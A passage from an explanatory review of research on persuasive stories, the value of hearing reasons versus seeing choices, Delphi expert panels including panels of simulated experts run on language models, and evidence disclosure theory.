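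In one example of how an adviser might use this freedom, the true chance of success is 66 percent under the old executive and 50 percent under the new one, who arrives in year six. To get a high estimate, the adviser moves the arrival to year three, which credits the new executive with more of the good years. The adviser then claims a 33 percent chance of success before the change and 72 percent after it.

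Investors made higher estimates when their advisers wanted high ones, and their estimates were further from the truth when their advisers were biased. This happened even when investors knew that the adviser had seen only the public record. Investors were more likely to believe a story when the researchers improved its fit. In one task, investors saw the true process and an adviser's story and had to say which was closer to the truth. They chose the adviser's story 49 percent of the time.

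Barron and Fries also tried to protect investors by disclosing the adviser's incentives to them, by nudging them, and by giving them private information of their own. None of these measures brought the average investor closer to the truth. The failure of disclosure counts especially against the second view, which relies on readers discounting reasons once they know how those reasons arise.

### Experiments with causal stories

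In *Causal Narratives*, Charles and Kendall (2025) tested the theory of causal diagrams. Participants saw a table with a choice (blue or green), a symbol and an outcome (on or off). They decided how often to choose blue, and earned a dollar if the outcome was on, minus a cost that grew with distance from an even split. In the main table the choice had no effect on the outcome, so an even split was best. But one symbol appeared only when the choice was blue and the outcome was on.

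Some participants then read a story recommending that they choose blue more often, because the symbol appears only with blue and the outcome is always on when the symbol appears. Others read a story that used the same table to recommend green. Both stories described real patterns. Among 1,527 online participants, average choices differed by 18 percentage points between the two stories, and results were similar among 103 university students in a laboratory. This gap is only about half the minimum of 34 points that the theory predicts.

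Almost half of the online participants also followed the blue story to some extent when the accompanying table did not contain the pattern. Charles and Kendall suspected inattention or a wish to please the experimenters, but excluding these participants hardly changed the main result. In another version, choosing green raised the chance of success from one third to two thirds, but many people who read the blue story still chose blue more than half the time.

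Two results fit poorly with the third view. The bare instruction to choose blue more often than green worked almost as well as the full blue story, so the explanation added little to the advice. Charles and Kendall think this is because many people had already thought of the blue story themselves. Before reading anything, half the online participants leaned toward blue and only a quarter stayed close to an even split. Many people were already making the mistake, so withholding explanations would not have protected them from it.

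Participants who saw two competing stories also took both into account. Their average choices usually fell in between, and 92 percent thought that either story might be true. The basic versions of both theories instead assume that people choose a single story.

An honest speaker can give a false explanation. Charles and Kendall paid other participants to write advice for people who would do the task later. About half the advice described causal relationships that did not exist, and people who received such advice from believers in the blue story made the same mistake.

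### Stories that outlast their correction

People who are persuaded by a story might still be able to discard it once they learn it is worthless. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, tested this with 1,500 people who estimated what share of analysts had a positive opinion of an imaginary company. With no other information, the best estimate was 50 percent. Participants saw one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a paragraph of reasons, such as praise for the company's managers. They then learned whether the analyst had been talking about this company or a different one. Participants who learned it was a different one should have returned to an estimate of 50 percent.

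After a verdict about the wrong company, people's estimates remained 1.3 points from 50 in the direction of the verdict when it came without reasons, and 4.2 points when it came with reasons. The difference was about as large in another experiment, in which people knew from the start that the analyst was talking about a different company. With more neutral reasons, the difference was 0.9 points and could have been due to chance. People were also more confident after the false stories, although their estimates were worse.

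The effects are small, and the stories are not interpretations of shared data in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's sense. But the experiment comes closer than the others to comparing a decision alone with a decision and its reasons, and it is direct evidence against free disposal. The participants knew the reasons were irrelevant and had a financial incentive to ignore them. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues likewise found that uninformative details in a narrative systematically changed people's beliefs.

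### Competing stories and advance commitment

An obvious reply is that listeners usually hear more than one story. Competition helped in Barron and Fries's experiment, where advisers facing a better-fitting story made their own stories fit better and exaggerated less. Charles and Kendall's participants also compromised between opposing stories, which in their main table brought them closer to the right choice.

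But competition favors stories that fit the data well, whether or not they are true. Suppose an honest adviser wants to lower the fund investor's forecast from 75 percent back to 50. The truth fits too poorly to beat the broker's story. The adviser would do better to say that each year's result had its own cause and was bound to happen. That story fits perfectly and returns the investor to the prior, which happens to be the correct forecast. If the fund had failed four times in a row, the correct forecast would be 17 percent, and the same story would bring the investor back up to 50. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that competing persuaders often neutralize the data, so people learn too little from it.

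Requiring speakers to state their interpretation before they see the data helps more. If the broker must announce in advance that the market will change after year two, this story will fit better than the truth and raise the forecast in 23 percent of records. In another 23 percent it will fit better but lower the forecast, so on average the broker gains nothing. For much the same reason, experimental economists have begun to register their hypotheses publicly before collecting data.

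Ispano (2023), in *The perils of a coherent narrative*, studies listeners who hear an interpretation before the news arrives and accept it only if it correctly implies how often each kind of news will occur. Ispano finds that the persuader and the listeners can both benefit if the persuader may instead offer different interpretations for different news, even if these are inconsistent with one another.

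Vague advance statements are also less of a safeguard. A political campaign can suggest before the vote that the election might be rigged, and repeat the suggestion only if its candidate loses. To prevent this, the campaign would have to say in advance what evidence would show the election was fair.

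## Whether hearing the reason helps more than seeing the choice

In the experiments on persuasive stories, researchers often paid advisers to push an estimate up or down, or wrote the stories themselves. In everyday life, people also ask for reasons from friends and coworkers who want them to decide well. The most direct way to test whether such reasons help is to show some people only another person's choice, show others the choice and the reason for it, and compare how well the two groups decide.

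### Advice without reasons

If people who hear reasons do better, the cause could be the reasons or simply being spoken to. In *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning*, Çelen, Kariv and Schotter (2010) tested the effect of words that contain no reasons. Their participants played 15 rounds in groups of eight. In each round, a computer drew a number between −10 and 10 for every player. The players took turns predicting whether the eight numbers added up to more than zero (A) or less than zero (B), and earned $2 if they were right. Each player knew only their own number and the answer of the player just before them.

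Players chose a cutoff before seeing their own number. The computer then recorded A if their number was above the cutoff and B if it was below. The cutoff shows how much weight a player gave to the previous answer, since someone who ignored it would choose 0. If the first player answered A, their number was probably positive. Positive numbers average 5, so the second player should choose a cutoff of −5. Later players should rely on the previous answer more, because it also reflects the answers before it. After an A, the ideal cutoff is −6.25 for the third player and −8.2 for the eighth.

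In a second version, players received one word of advice from the previous player, either A or B, instead of seeing that player's answer. The adviser earned an extra $1 if the next player was right. Advisers' own answers were the best advice they could give, so an ideal player would treat the advice exactly like the action. In theory, players could also settle into giving random advice that everyone ignores, but no stable pattern makes the advice more informative than the actions.

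Players moved their cutoff toward the previous player's action 44 percent of the time and toward the previous player's advice 74 percent of the time. When they did, they moved it about equally far in both versions. Players were right 62.5 percent of the time when they saw actions, 72.0 percent when they received advice, and 76.8 percent when they had both.

Players gave advice after seeing their number but committed to a cutoff before seeing it, which may partly explain why the advice helped. About one piece of advice in six contradicted the adviser's own action. To test whether the timing mattered, Çelen and colleagues ran another version without advice, in which players saw their number before they acted. Accuracy was 63.2 percent, hardly better than before. When a player's own number pointed to the opposite of the previous player's action, they copied that action 46.5 percent of the time,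 compared with about 71 percent if they had used the ideal cutoffs.

People made too little use of one another's actions, so anything that led them to follow one another more often would have raised their accuracy, even if it added no information. Çelen and colleagues call the result a puzzle. They suggest that giving advice makes people rethink the problem, and that the next player trusts the advice for that reason. Nobody explained their advice, so the experiment doesn't measure what reasons add. But it means that a gain from hearing reasons could come partly from people being more willing to follow someone who speaks to them.

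### Fifteen financial questions

*Explanations* (Graeber, Roth and Schesch, 2024) compared choices with and without reasons on a large scale. It used 15 financial questions that have either an objectively correct answer or one widely accepted by economists. One question is whether savings earning 2.5 percent interest will buy more, the same or less after a year in which prices rise by 3 percent. Others are about whether actively managed funds beat passive ones and whether small miners produce most Bitcoin.

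In the first stage, 466 Americans recorded 6,910 explanations, typically about 26 seconds long. These speakers could win a $10 bonus if a listener later gave the right answer, and the listeners knew this. In the second stage, 1,103 other people answered each question, saw the answer of a randomly chosen speaker, and could then change their own. For each question, a random fifth of them saw only the speaker's answer, and the rest also heard the recording. The researchers added data from two similar experiments to the answer-only group.

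In the 2024 figures, seeing only another person's answer raised accuracy from 55.4 to 59.5 percent, while hearing the explanation as well raised it from 55.2 to 62.7 percent. Explanations therefore added about 3.4 percentage points to the gain from seeing the choice alone. Graeber, Roth and Schesch are more cautious in their February 2026 revision of *Explanations*, writing that explanations only "somewhat" improve average accuracy.

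Seeing someone's choice can help even if that person has no private information. In *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), everyone had the same public data, and people chose the best action more often when they could also see what others had done. In the financial experiment, some people knew facts about finance that others did not. This makes it a better test of whether reasons can convey private information than the logic puzzles, where everyone had all the facts they needed.

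Most of the added benefit came from listeners who were wrong and met a speaker who was right. The table shows how often listeners adopted a speaker's answer when it differed from their own. It also includes two experiments in which people saw the speaker's stated confidence or read a transcript of the recording.

| What people received | Wrong listeners who adopted a right answer | Right listeners who adopted a wrong answer |
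|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 42.8 percent | 23.1 percent |
| Choice and stated confidence | 43.4 percent | 22.4 percent |
| Choice and transcript | 50.9 percent | 22.0 percent |
| Choice and recording | 55.8 percent | 22.9 percent |

In about 21 percent of the pairings in the main experiment, the listener was wrong and the speaker was right. Recordings made these listeners 13 percentage points more likely to switch, which adds about 2.8 points to overall accuracy.

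Listeners did not also adopt more wrong answers, as they would have if the recordings, like one-word advice, had merely made them more willing to follow a speaker. The explanations must therefore have contained something that distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was more than a sign of the speaker's confidence, since people who saw that confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 did no better than those who saw only the choice.

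For people who had answered wrong, transcripts had about 60 percent of the effect of the recordings, and the speaker's voice accounts for the rest. Some of what made speakers influential was unrelated to their accuracy in a particular case. Explanations by men and by more educated people won over more listeners, and those by Black speakers won over fewer, although the researchers told listeners nothing about who was speaking.

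The last column of the table is less encouraging. Listeners adopted wrong answers as often when they heard a bad argument as when they saw the answer alone, although hearing a bad argument ought to have made them less likely to. Some bad arguments were very persuasive. A common one, that active funds can react quickly to market changes, made listeners who had the right answer over 20 points more likely to switch to the wrong one. Since the average effect was about zero, other explanations for wrong answers must have put listeners off.

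The gap between the effect on listeners who were wrong and the effect on those who were right also varied by question. It was largest, at 26 points, for a question on compound interest, where a listener can check the reasoning with a little arithmetic. It was slightly negative for a question about how volatility affects the value of a call option, a contract that gives its owner the right to buy a stock at a set price.

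### Why the explanations helped

Speakers who were right gave better arguments. Research assistants listed the arguments in every recording and sorted the recordings into four types. For example, a sound argument against active funds is that they charge higher fees. A fallacious argument in their favor is that their managers can predict the market. One speaker gave the irrelevant argument that "actively sounds better than passively". The table shows what listeners heard when they disagreed with the speaker.

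| Best argument in the explanation | Speaker right, listener wrong | Speaker wrong, listener right |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 55.8 percent | 4.7 percent |
| Fallacious | 10.5 percent | 51.0 percent |
| Irrelevant | 17.7 percent | 22.6 percent |
| None | 16.0 percent | 21.8 percent |

These two situations were about equally common. So for a listener who could recognize the types and knew how common each was, the odds would be 12 to 1 that someone who disagreed and gave a sound argument was right, and almost 5 to 1 that someone who disagreed and gave a fallacious one was wrong.

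If listeners had switched whenever they heard a sound argument and at no other time, they would have adopted right answers just as often as they did, 55.8 percent of the time. But they would have adopted wrong answers only 4.7 percent of the time, instead of 22.9 percent. That would have added nearly four more points to overall accuracy, more than the explanations actually added. This is an upper limit, because a person often needs to know some finance to see what is wrong with an argument. Still, the explanations contained much more information than listeners used.

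Even when arguments were of the same type, listeners were far more likely to adopt right answers than wrong ones. Graeber and colleagues estimate that argument type accounts for at most a quarter of the difference between the effects on wrong and right listeners, and they attribute about 60 percent to what they call richness. To measure it, they had the language model GPT-4 score each explanation from 0 to 10 for how detailed, well organized and nuanced it was, and for how well it fitted the question. Explanations of right answers scored 0.76 standard deviations higher on average than explanations of wrong ones. An increase of one standard deviation in the score went with an 11.8-point rise in the share of listeners who adopted the answer.

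Richness might just be a sign of better arguments that the four types don't capture. An experiment in a 2026 version of *Explanations* tested this by varying how richly speakers' points were worded while keeping the arguments the same, as judged by independent readers. People were more likely to adopt the answer when the wording was richer. Richer explanations also led more people to adopt the answer whether or not it was right.

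So the listeners were partly responding to presentation, which was a good guide to who knew the answer because those speakers had more to say. Speakers who were guessing had no reason to hide it, since they earned the bonus only if the listener got the answer right. About 13 percent of the recordings just repeated the question or answer, and some speakers admitted they had no idea. Speakers also had to record their explanation before selecting their answer. Many had probably made up their minds by then, but they did not have to defend an answer they had already submitted.

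Graeber and colleagues warn that the link between richness and truth may weaken or reverse when speakers want to persuade, and note that conspiracy theories are often very rich. Language models can write a detailed, well-organized case for almost any answer, so richness may also be a poor guide to AI explanations. People don't seem to compensate by spotting dishonest speakers. In an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy that Graeber and colleagues cite, viewers could not tell when people on video were lying about a news story they had been paid to invent. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that, in a laboratory test of messages that cost nothing to send, letting senders write freely instead of sending a number made the exchange more efficient overall but benefited senders more than receivers.

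### Beliefs that suit the listener

The participants in the financial experiment had no reason to prefer one answer to another. People often do have one, and economists call a belief held because it is convenient a motivated belief. In *Are Biases Contagious?*, Grunewald, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when two people with the same motive talk to each other.

Participants played in pairs, as A and B. Player A divided £5, either equally or with £4 for themselves and £1 for B. Player B then divided another £5. Half of the B players had the same two options, and the other half had to split the money equally. B never learned what A had done, but earned £2.50 for guessing correctly whether A had been fair. Since A did not know which options B had, B's options were no evidence about A's choice. Even so, 62 percent of the B players who could take the larger share thought A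 had been unfair, compared with 42 percent of those who could not. Of those who took the larger share, about 90 percent said A had done the same.

This 20-point gap measures how far a convenient excuse distorted people's beliefs. Before making their choice and their guess, some B players chatted by text for three minutes with another B player who had the same options. The gap among these players was only 7 points, so talking to someone with the same motive reduced the distortion.

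In other sessions, all B players first read two opposing quotations. The actor Javier Bardem said we live in selfish times, and the singer Jon Pardi said he was surrounded by good people. The gap was then 10 points without a chat and 16 with one. The 6-point increase could be due to chance, but the chat's effect differed significantly from its effect in the sessions without quotations. Grunewald and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that communication "aggravates" motivated beliefs when people have seen opposing opinions. In their May version they wrote only that it lets these beliefs persist, which describes the data better.

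The quotations did not noticeably change what people said in the chats, but they made partners' beliefs less similar. This seemed to happen mainly when one partner said something that contradicted the convenient belief. Grunewald and colleagues suggest that people who have seen support for both sides find it easier to disregard the side they don't like. This explanation is tentative because they did not design the experiment to test it, and they ran the sessions with quotations later, with a somewhat different mix of people.

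The experiment compares talking with not communicating at all, so it can't show whether hearing reasons helps more than seeing the other person's choice. The chat partners also had no evidence about player A to share. The experiment does show that a listener's own motives can matter as much as the speaker's. Everyone in a chat had the same interest and no reason to deceive their partner, yet conversation corrected the bias in one setting and not in another.

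### What people leave out when they pass on a reason

Listeners in the financial experiment heard each speaker directly, but outside the laboratory people often hear reasons secondhand. In the experiments on logic puzzles, arguments survived eight retellings because people who understood an argument could rebuild its missing parts. But people can't work out how good a source was in the same way, so that information is lost unless each person passes it on.

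Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, measured how much information survives a single retelling. Participants heard recorded forecasts about house prices in an American city and the revenue of a retail company, then recorded their own versions for other people. The forecasts predicted either rising or falling growth and came from either a reliable or an unreliable source. In some recordings, the reliable speaker was fluent and cited credentials and respectable evidence, while the unreliable one hesitated and admitted to knowing little. In others, the speakers differed only in their use of words such as "definitely" and "possibly". Participants could earn a bonus if their version changed listeners' beliefs by the same amount as the original did.

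Other people then heard either the original or a retold version. In the retold versions, the forecast's direction had about a third less effect on what listeners thought it had predicted, and the source's reliability had about 90 percent less effect on how reliable they thought the forecast was. Among people who heard the originals, reliable forecasts changed beliefs about twice as much as unreliable ones. After one retelling, both changed beliefs by about the same amount. Listeners gave unreliable forecasts too much weight and reliable ones too little, but did not become more trusting on average.

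Knowing the source of a claim can determine whether the claim is useful at all. Suppose your own evidence is right 75 percent of the time, and a friend passes on a claim from a source that is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90 percent of the time, or an amateur, who is right 55 percent of the time. If you know which it is, you can follow the expert and ignore the amateur, and you will be right 82.5 percent of the time on average. If your friend doesn't mention the source, the claim has a 72.5 percent chance of being right. That is less reliable than your own evidence, so you do best to ignore the claim, and you will be right 75 percent of the time, the same as if you had never heard it.

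Graeber, Noy and Roth conclude that participants left out the forecast's reliability because it didn't come to mind while they were talking. Only about a third of the retold versions mentioned it. Saving time doesn't explain the omission, since the longest tenth, which were about as long as the originals, mentioned it even less often. Participants remembered the reliability and could describe it accurately when asked. They considered it as important as the forecast itself, and most expected it to be easier to pass on. When they were explicitly paid to pass on both, the loss of reliability information fell to about 70 percent, still more than twice the loss for the forecast's direction. The difference disappeared when a message on the recording screen reminded them to mention both.

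This need not conflict with the financial experiment, where seeing a speaker's confidence made no difference. Many of these forecasts also included credentials and sources, which are better grounds for deciding how far to trust someone than a rating of how sure the speaker feels.

Similar losses occur in organizations. Graeber, Noy and Roth cite a review that found that several qualifiers disappeared when officials condensed the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons into an executive summary. They also cite anecdotal reports that doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift are especially likely to leave out how certain they are of a diagnosis. The next doctor would then trust tentative diagnoses too much and firm ones too little.

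The colleague could provide the missing reminder by asking how sure the doctor is and why. But Graeber, Noy and Roth found that in a large collection of everyday English conversations, people who asked for information almost never asked how reliable it was. When a question did hint at reliability, the answer was much more likely to mention it.

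## Whether experts should share reasons or only estimates

Organizations that consult experts can avoid some of this loss by asking everyone for estimates and reasons in writing. A common way to do so is the Delphi method, which RAND, an American research organization, developed in the 1950s for defense forecasting. Belton, Wright and colleagues, in *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, describe the usual procedure:

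1. Each expert privately answers a question, such as how likely a shortage of some drug is.
2. A facilitator collects the answers and sends everyone an anonymous summary.
3. Each expert privately revises their answer or keeps it.
4. The facilitator repeats the second and third steps until the answers settle, then combines the final ones, usually by taking their mean or median.

Some facilitators report only numbers, such as the median and the range, while others also share the experts' reasons. Comparing the two kinds of panel shows what the reasons add, just as the financial experiment compared hearing an explanation with seeing only a choice. But reasons can add less in these panels, because an estimate gives more information than a yes-or-no choice.

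Experts who share only a number leave out the evidence behind it. If two experts both put the chance of a shortage at 70 percent, the panel may be able to learn from their reasons whether they have separate evidence or have read the same report.

Sharing reasons also gives everyone more to read. Belton and colleagues had 252 people make ten short-term forecasts and read 6 to 18 other answers to each question, each with a short reason. Even with the largest panels, participants found the work about as demanding as ordinary computer tasks. Long reasons from specialists would take more effort to read. A facilitator can condense them, but *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that this may introduce the facilitator's own bias.

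### Accuracy and agreement

Experts' estimates usually move closer together from one round to the next, but this alone does not make the panel's answer more accurate. Suppose the true value is 100 and five experts estimate 60, 80, 90, 130 and 180. They are off by 36 on average, and their median is 90. After seeing the median, each moves halfway toward it, to 75, 85, 90, 110 and 135. The experts' average error falls to 19, but the median is still 90, so a client who uses the median has gained nothing from the second round.

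The mean does improve, from 108 to 99, because the highest estimate comes down. But the client could have limited that estimate's influence by using the median instead. The median changes only if someone's estimate crosses it. People who see only the median have a number to move toward but no reason to go past it. An explanation can give them that reason, for example that the usual data are out of date.

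This makes it harder to interpret an experiment by Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*. Students answered 16 questions, such as the height of the tallest building, and then answered them again. Some worked alone. Before answering again, others saw the estimates and confidence ratings of a group of eight to ten people and discussed the question online for 90 seconds. Students who worked alone did no better on any question the second time, while those who talked did significantly better on 12 of the 16. On the building question, the typical error fell from 1,723 to 1,148 feet in one of the two discussion conditions.

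These are the errors of individuals, like the 36 and 19 in the example. Gürçay and colleagues suggest that people average their first estimate with the group's median, and give their own more weight the more group members they think they can outperform. That process would not change the median of a group with an odd number of members. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the numbers, because students who talked received both.

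### Numbers with and without reasons

The best-known summary of the early research is Rowe and Wright's review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi panels were more accurate than simple averages of independent estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They also beat ordinary discussion groups by five studies to one, with two ties, but did not consistently beat other structured methods. This is fairly good evidence for the method as a whole but weaker evidence for sharing reasons, because panels did this much less often in earlier decades than they do now.

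Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1974 experiment by Best in which a panel that received both numbers and reasons was more accurate than a panel that received only numbers. They also cite Rowe, Wright and McColl's *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (2005), which found that statistics and arguments each improved accuracy compared with no feedback. This second result is weaker evidence for sharing reasons, since arguments could be better than no feedback without being any more useful than statistics.

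Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, used 20 general-knowledge questions to test two additions to the usual feedback, which was the median and quartiles of the panel's answers. Adding percentiles gave people a more detailed picture of one another's opinions but did not improve their answers. Adding a relevant fact improved their answers and led them to change more of them. However, a fact that researchers already know to be relevant is probably more useful than the average expert's reason.

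Sharing estimates without reasons can also fail to improve accuracy. Gürçay and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Lorenz, Rauhut and others in which people spent five rounds estimating quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland. In some conditions they saw the group's average or everyone's individual estimates. According to the experimenters, these groups were no more accurate than people who saw nothing about the others' answers. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports substantial social influence among people who saw only a summary of others' answers, so the result was not due to people ignoring such numbers.

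Good comparisons are scarce partly because they need many participants. Panel members influence one another, so researchers comparing whole panels must count each panel as a single observation. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, calculate that a reliable comparison of panels of five with panels of nine would take 60 panels of each size, or 840 people. One earlier study of panel size had at most seven panels of each size, and another had only one of each. Comparing panels that share reasons with panels that share only estimates poses the same problem. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, called the Delphi method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. The later studies answer part of that criticism, but not the part about reasons.

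### Who changes their estimate

A panel can improve if the members who are wrong change their opinions more than those who are right. There is some sign that they do. *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* mentions earlier research in which people with more expertise changed their opinions less, though the size of this difference may depend on the kind of feedback.

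But people may also hold firm, or persuade others, for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright reviewed social psychology research and concluded that an expert's confidence may signal status rather than expertise. They also found that consensus strongly influences people, so anonymity does not remove all the pressure to conform.

To study these influences without assembling whole panels, Bolger and colleagues used answers and reasons they had collected in advance. Belton and colleagues measured how demanding people found the reading in the same experiment. After each yes-or-no forecast, participants saw a set of answers, two thirds of which always disagreed with their own. The majority view therefore gave no information about the correct answer, so participants could learn only from the reasons.

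Participants who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were more likely to switch. Those who were less confident at first were no more likely to switch, although the researchers had expected them to be. On average, giving three different reasons for each side produced no more switching than giving one reason in several wordings. Panel size affected how often people switched but not how much their accuracy improved, so more switching does not necessarily mean that a panel is learning more.

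### Discussion before a private estimate

In a Delphi panel, an expert who doesn't understand someone's reason usually has to wait for the next round to find out more. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") lets experts talk to each other instead. They first study the question and give a private estimate. They then see one another's estimates, discuss the differences, and give a second private estimate. The organizer averages the second estimates, so the experts don't have to agree on a joint answer.

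*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) cites work by Hanea and colleagues (2021) and Fraser and colleagues (2023) in which discussion improved experts' calibration (how well their stated probabilities matched how often events happened), even when the experts had the same background materials. The experts may still have known different things, but discussion can also help people notice what they missed in a document they have all read, as it does with reasoning puzzles.

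Discussion may be especially useful when everyone starts with the same bias, which averaging cannot remove. In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989), existing work groups forecast sales using Delphi or one of three other group methods. All four methods produced better forecasts than averaging the members' biased initial estimates. Because they did so despite differing in how much people talked, the result does not show that exchanging reasons caused the improvement.

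Organizers can also let people talk in small groups and then average across groups. Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of as few as four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. The groups did not hear one another, so one group's mistake could not spread to the next, as it could in a single large panel where everyone reads the same summary. But group members heard one another's numbers as well as their reasons, so this experiment can't show which helped.

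### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most of these questions have answers that someone can look up or that soon become known. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was a harder test. It brought together 80 superforecasters, who have unusually good records on short-run questions, and 89 experts on subjects such as artificial intelligence, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for reasons that made others' forecasts more accurate.

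The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. Nobody could demonstrate the right answer to a question about human extinction by 2100, so even a good argument left the other side free to disagree.

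*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament's organizer, gives scores for the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but made different mistakes. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent.

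The superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. A superforecaster who had deferred to the experts on everything would have been more accurate on the AI questions but less accurate on the climate ones. The scores therefore don't show that either group was generally wrong to keep its own views. People's short-run accuracy was also unrelated to their views on long-run risks.

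Months of argument in the tournament changed few minds, but the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Even the median did not beat a rule that just extrapolated current trends. Everyone in the tournament exchanged reasons, so nobody knows how well the same people would have done with numbers alone. Some arguments may have improved forecasts without bringing the two sides together.

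### Panels of language models

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three or four months, so researchers have begun to replace the experts with language models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 experts, such as an economist and a policy analyst, all simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Whether these experts can learn from one another depends on how much they really differ.

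Schneider and Schramm tested groups of three language models on 202 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known. The models forecast separately, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. The researchers scored each group's median forecast by log loss, which is lower when the forecast gives the actual outcome a higher probability. For groups of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with the same information, the loss fell from 0.501 to 0.481, which is about the same as raising the probability of the actual outcome from 60.6 to 61.8 percent. Groups of three copies of one model did slightly worse after the exchange, though this could be due to chance.

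The improvement is small and would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for the four comparisons the researchers made. They also gave some groups different pieces of information to see whether the models would pool them, but the information did not noticeably improve even the first forecasts, so the experiment provides little evidence about private signals. No group saw only numbers.

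In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had panels of five simulated experts predict how often various AI agents would succeed at hacking tasks. The predictions of the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by only about 5 percentage points on average. This test had a single round, so the panelists reached that accuracy without reading anyone else's reasons.

In a second test, Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Over the panels' two rounds, simulated experts run on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before feedback and 0.5 after it. The same simulated expert run on different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after it. The final agreement within a panel was therefore a poor guide to how certain the answer was, and Lorenz and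 Fritz recommend looking instead at the spread of the first estimates and the differences between models.

The reasons in this study also helped explain a gap between the models' estimates and those of the human experts. One question was how large a ransom is when a victim pays. In the briefing, the usual payment was $550,000 and 30 percent of victims paid. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, the average over all successful attacks. Their reasons showed that they were answering a different question from the human experts, while the estimates alone suggested a disagreement about ransoms. When the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 percent of the human median.

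Like the models, the human experts moved their estimates toward the panel's average in the second round, but their reasons cited that average much less often than the models' did. The humans' reasons left out something that had probably influenced them, as the shoppers' reasons did in the stockings study. Someone who read only the second round could mistake a partly copied estimate for an independent one.

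Sharing reasons is most likely to improve on sharing only estimates when one expert knows a fact that the others don't know but can check, or when the experts have understood the question differently. The direct evidence comes mainly from a few small or old experiments, and none of them shows how large the benefit would be for real expert panels. Organizers who ask for reasons should therefore collect independent estimates first and keep them, so that they can tell whether the discussion improved the panel's answer or only made its members agree.

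## Whether readers can allow for evidence that was left out

An expert who writes down reasons has to choose which facts to mention. Even if those facts are all true, they can mislead a reader who assumes the expert knew nothing else. Economists usually study this problem with a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer does. The seller can't put a false interpretation on the facts but can choose which ones to show. The basic result is that a buyer who expects sellers to leave out bad news can sometimes work out exactly what is missing.

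### Unraveling

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. Suppose restaurants have hygiene grades from 1 to 5, all equally common. Each owner wants customers to think the grade is as high as possible, and can either show them the certificate or hide it.

1. If no owner showed a certificate, customers would expect the average grade, which is 3. An owner with a 5 therefore gains by showing it.
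2. Customers now know that a missing certificate is not a 5. The remaining grades average 2.5, so an owner with a 4 shows it too.
3. The remaining grades now average 2, so an owner with a 3 shows it.
4. Grades 1 and 2 average 1.5, so an owner with a 2 shows it.
5. Only the owners with a 1 still hide their certificates, and customers know what a missing certificate means.

Economists call this unraveling. It would let Dan learn Carol's private signal in the information cascade even if she kept it to herself. Suppose Carol has a written test result and wants Dan to adopt the product, as she did. She would show him the result if it were good, so if she mentions only that Ann and Bob adopted, Dan can infer that it was bad. He then lowers his estimate of the chance that adopting is right from 75 to 57 percent, just as he would if she had told him.

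The argument depends on several conditions:

- Carol can prove her result. If she could invent one, a good result would mean little.
- Dan knows that she has a result.
- He knows which way she wants to influence him.
- He is skeptical enough to assume the worst when she says nothing, and she expects this.
- Showing the result costs her nothing.

Dan may not know what Carol wants. If cautious advisers wanted to seem bold and bold ones wanted to seem cautious, a reader would have no worst case to assume. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, in *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, found that readers did better in games without such circular incentives, while senders did better in games with them. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), uncertainty about a sender's disclosure costs can lead senders to reveal bad news systematically.

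### When the writer may have nothing to show

In 1985 Ronald Dye explained why people can withhold unfavorable evidence when their audience can't tell whether they have any. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the seller has a 50 percent chance of knowing it. A seller who knows the quality reveals it if it is above some cutoff t. A seller whose product is exactly at the cutoff does equally well by revealing the quality or staying silent, so t must equal the quality that buyers expect when a seller is silent.

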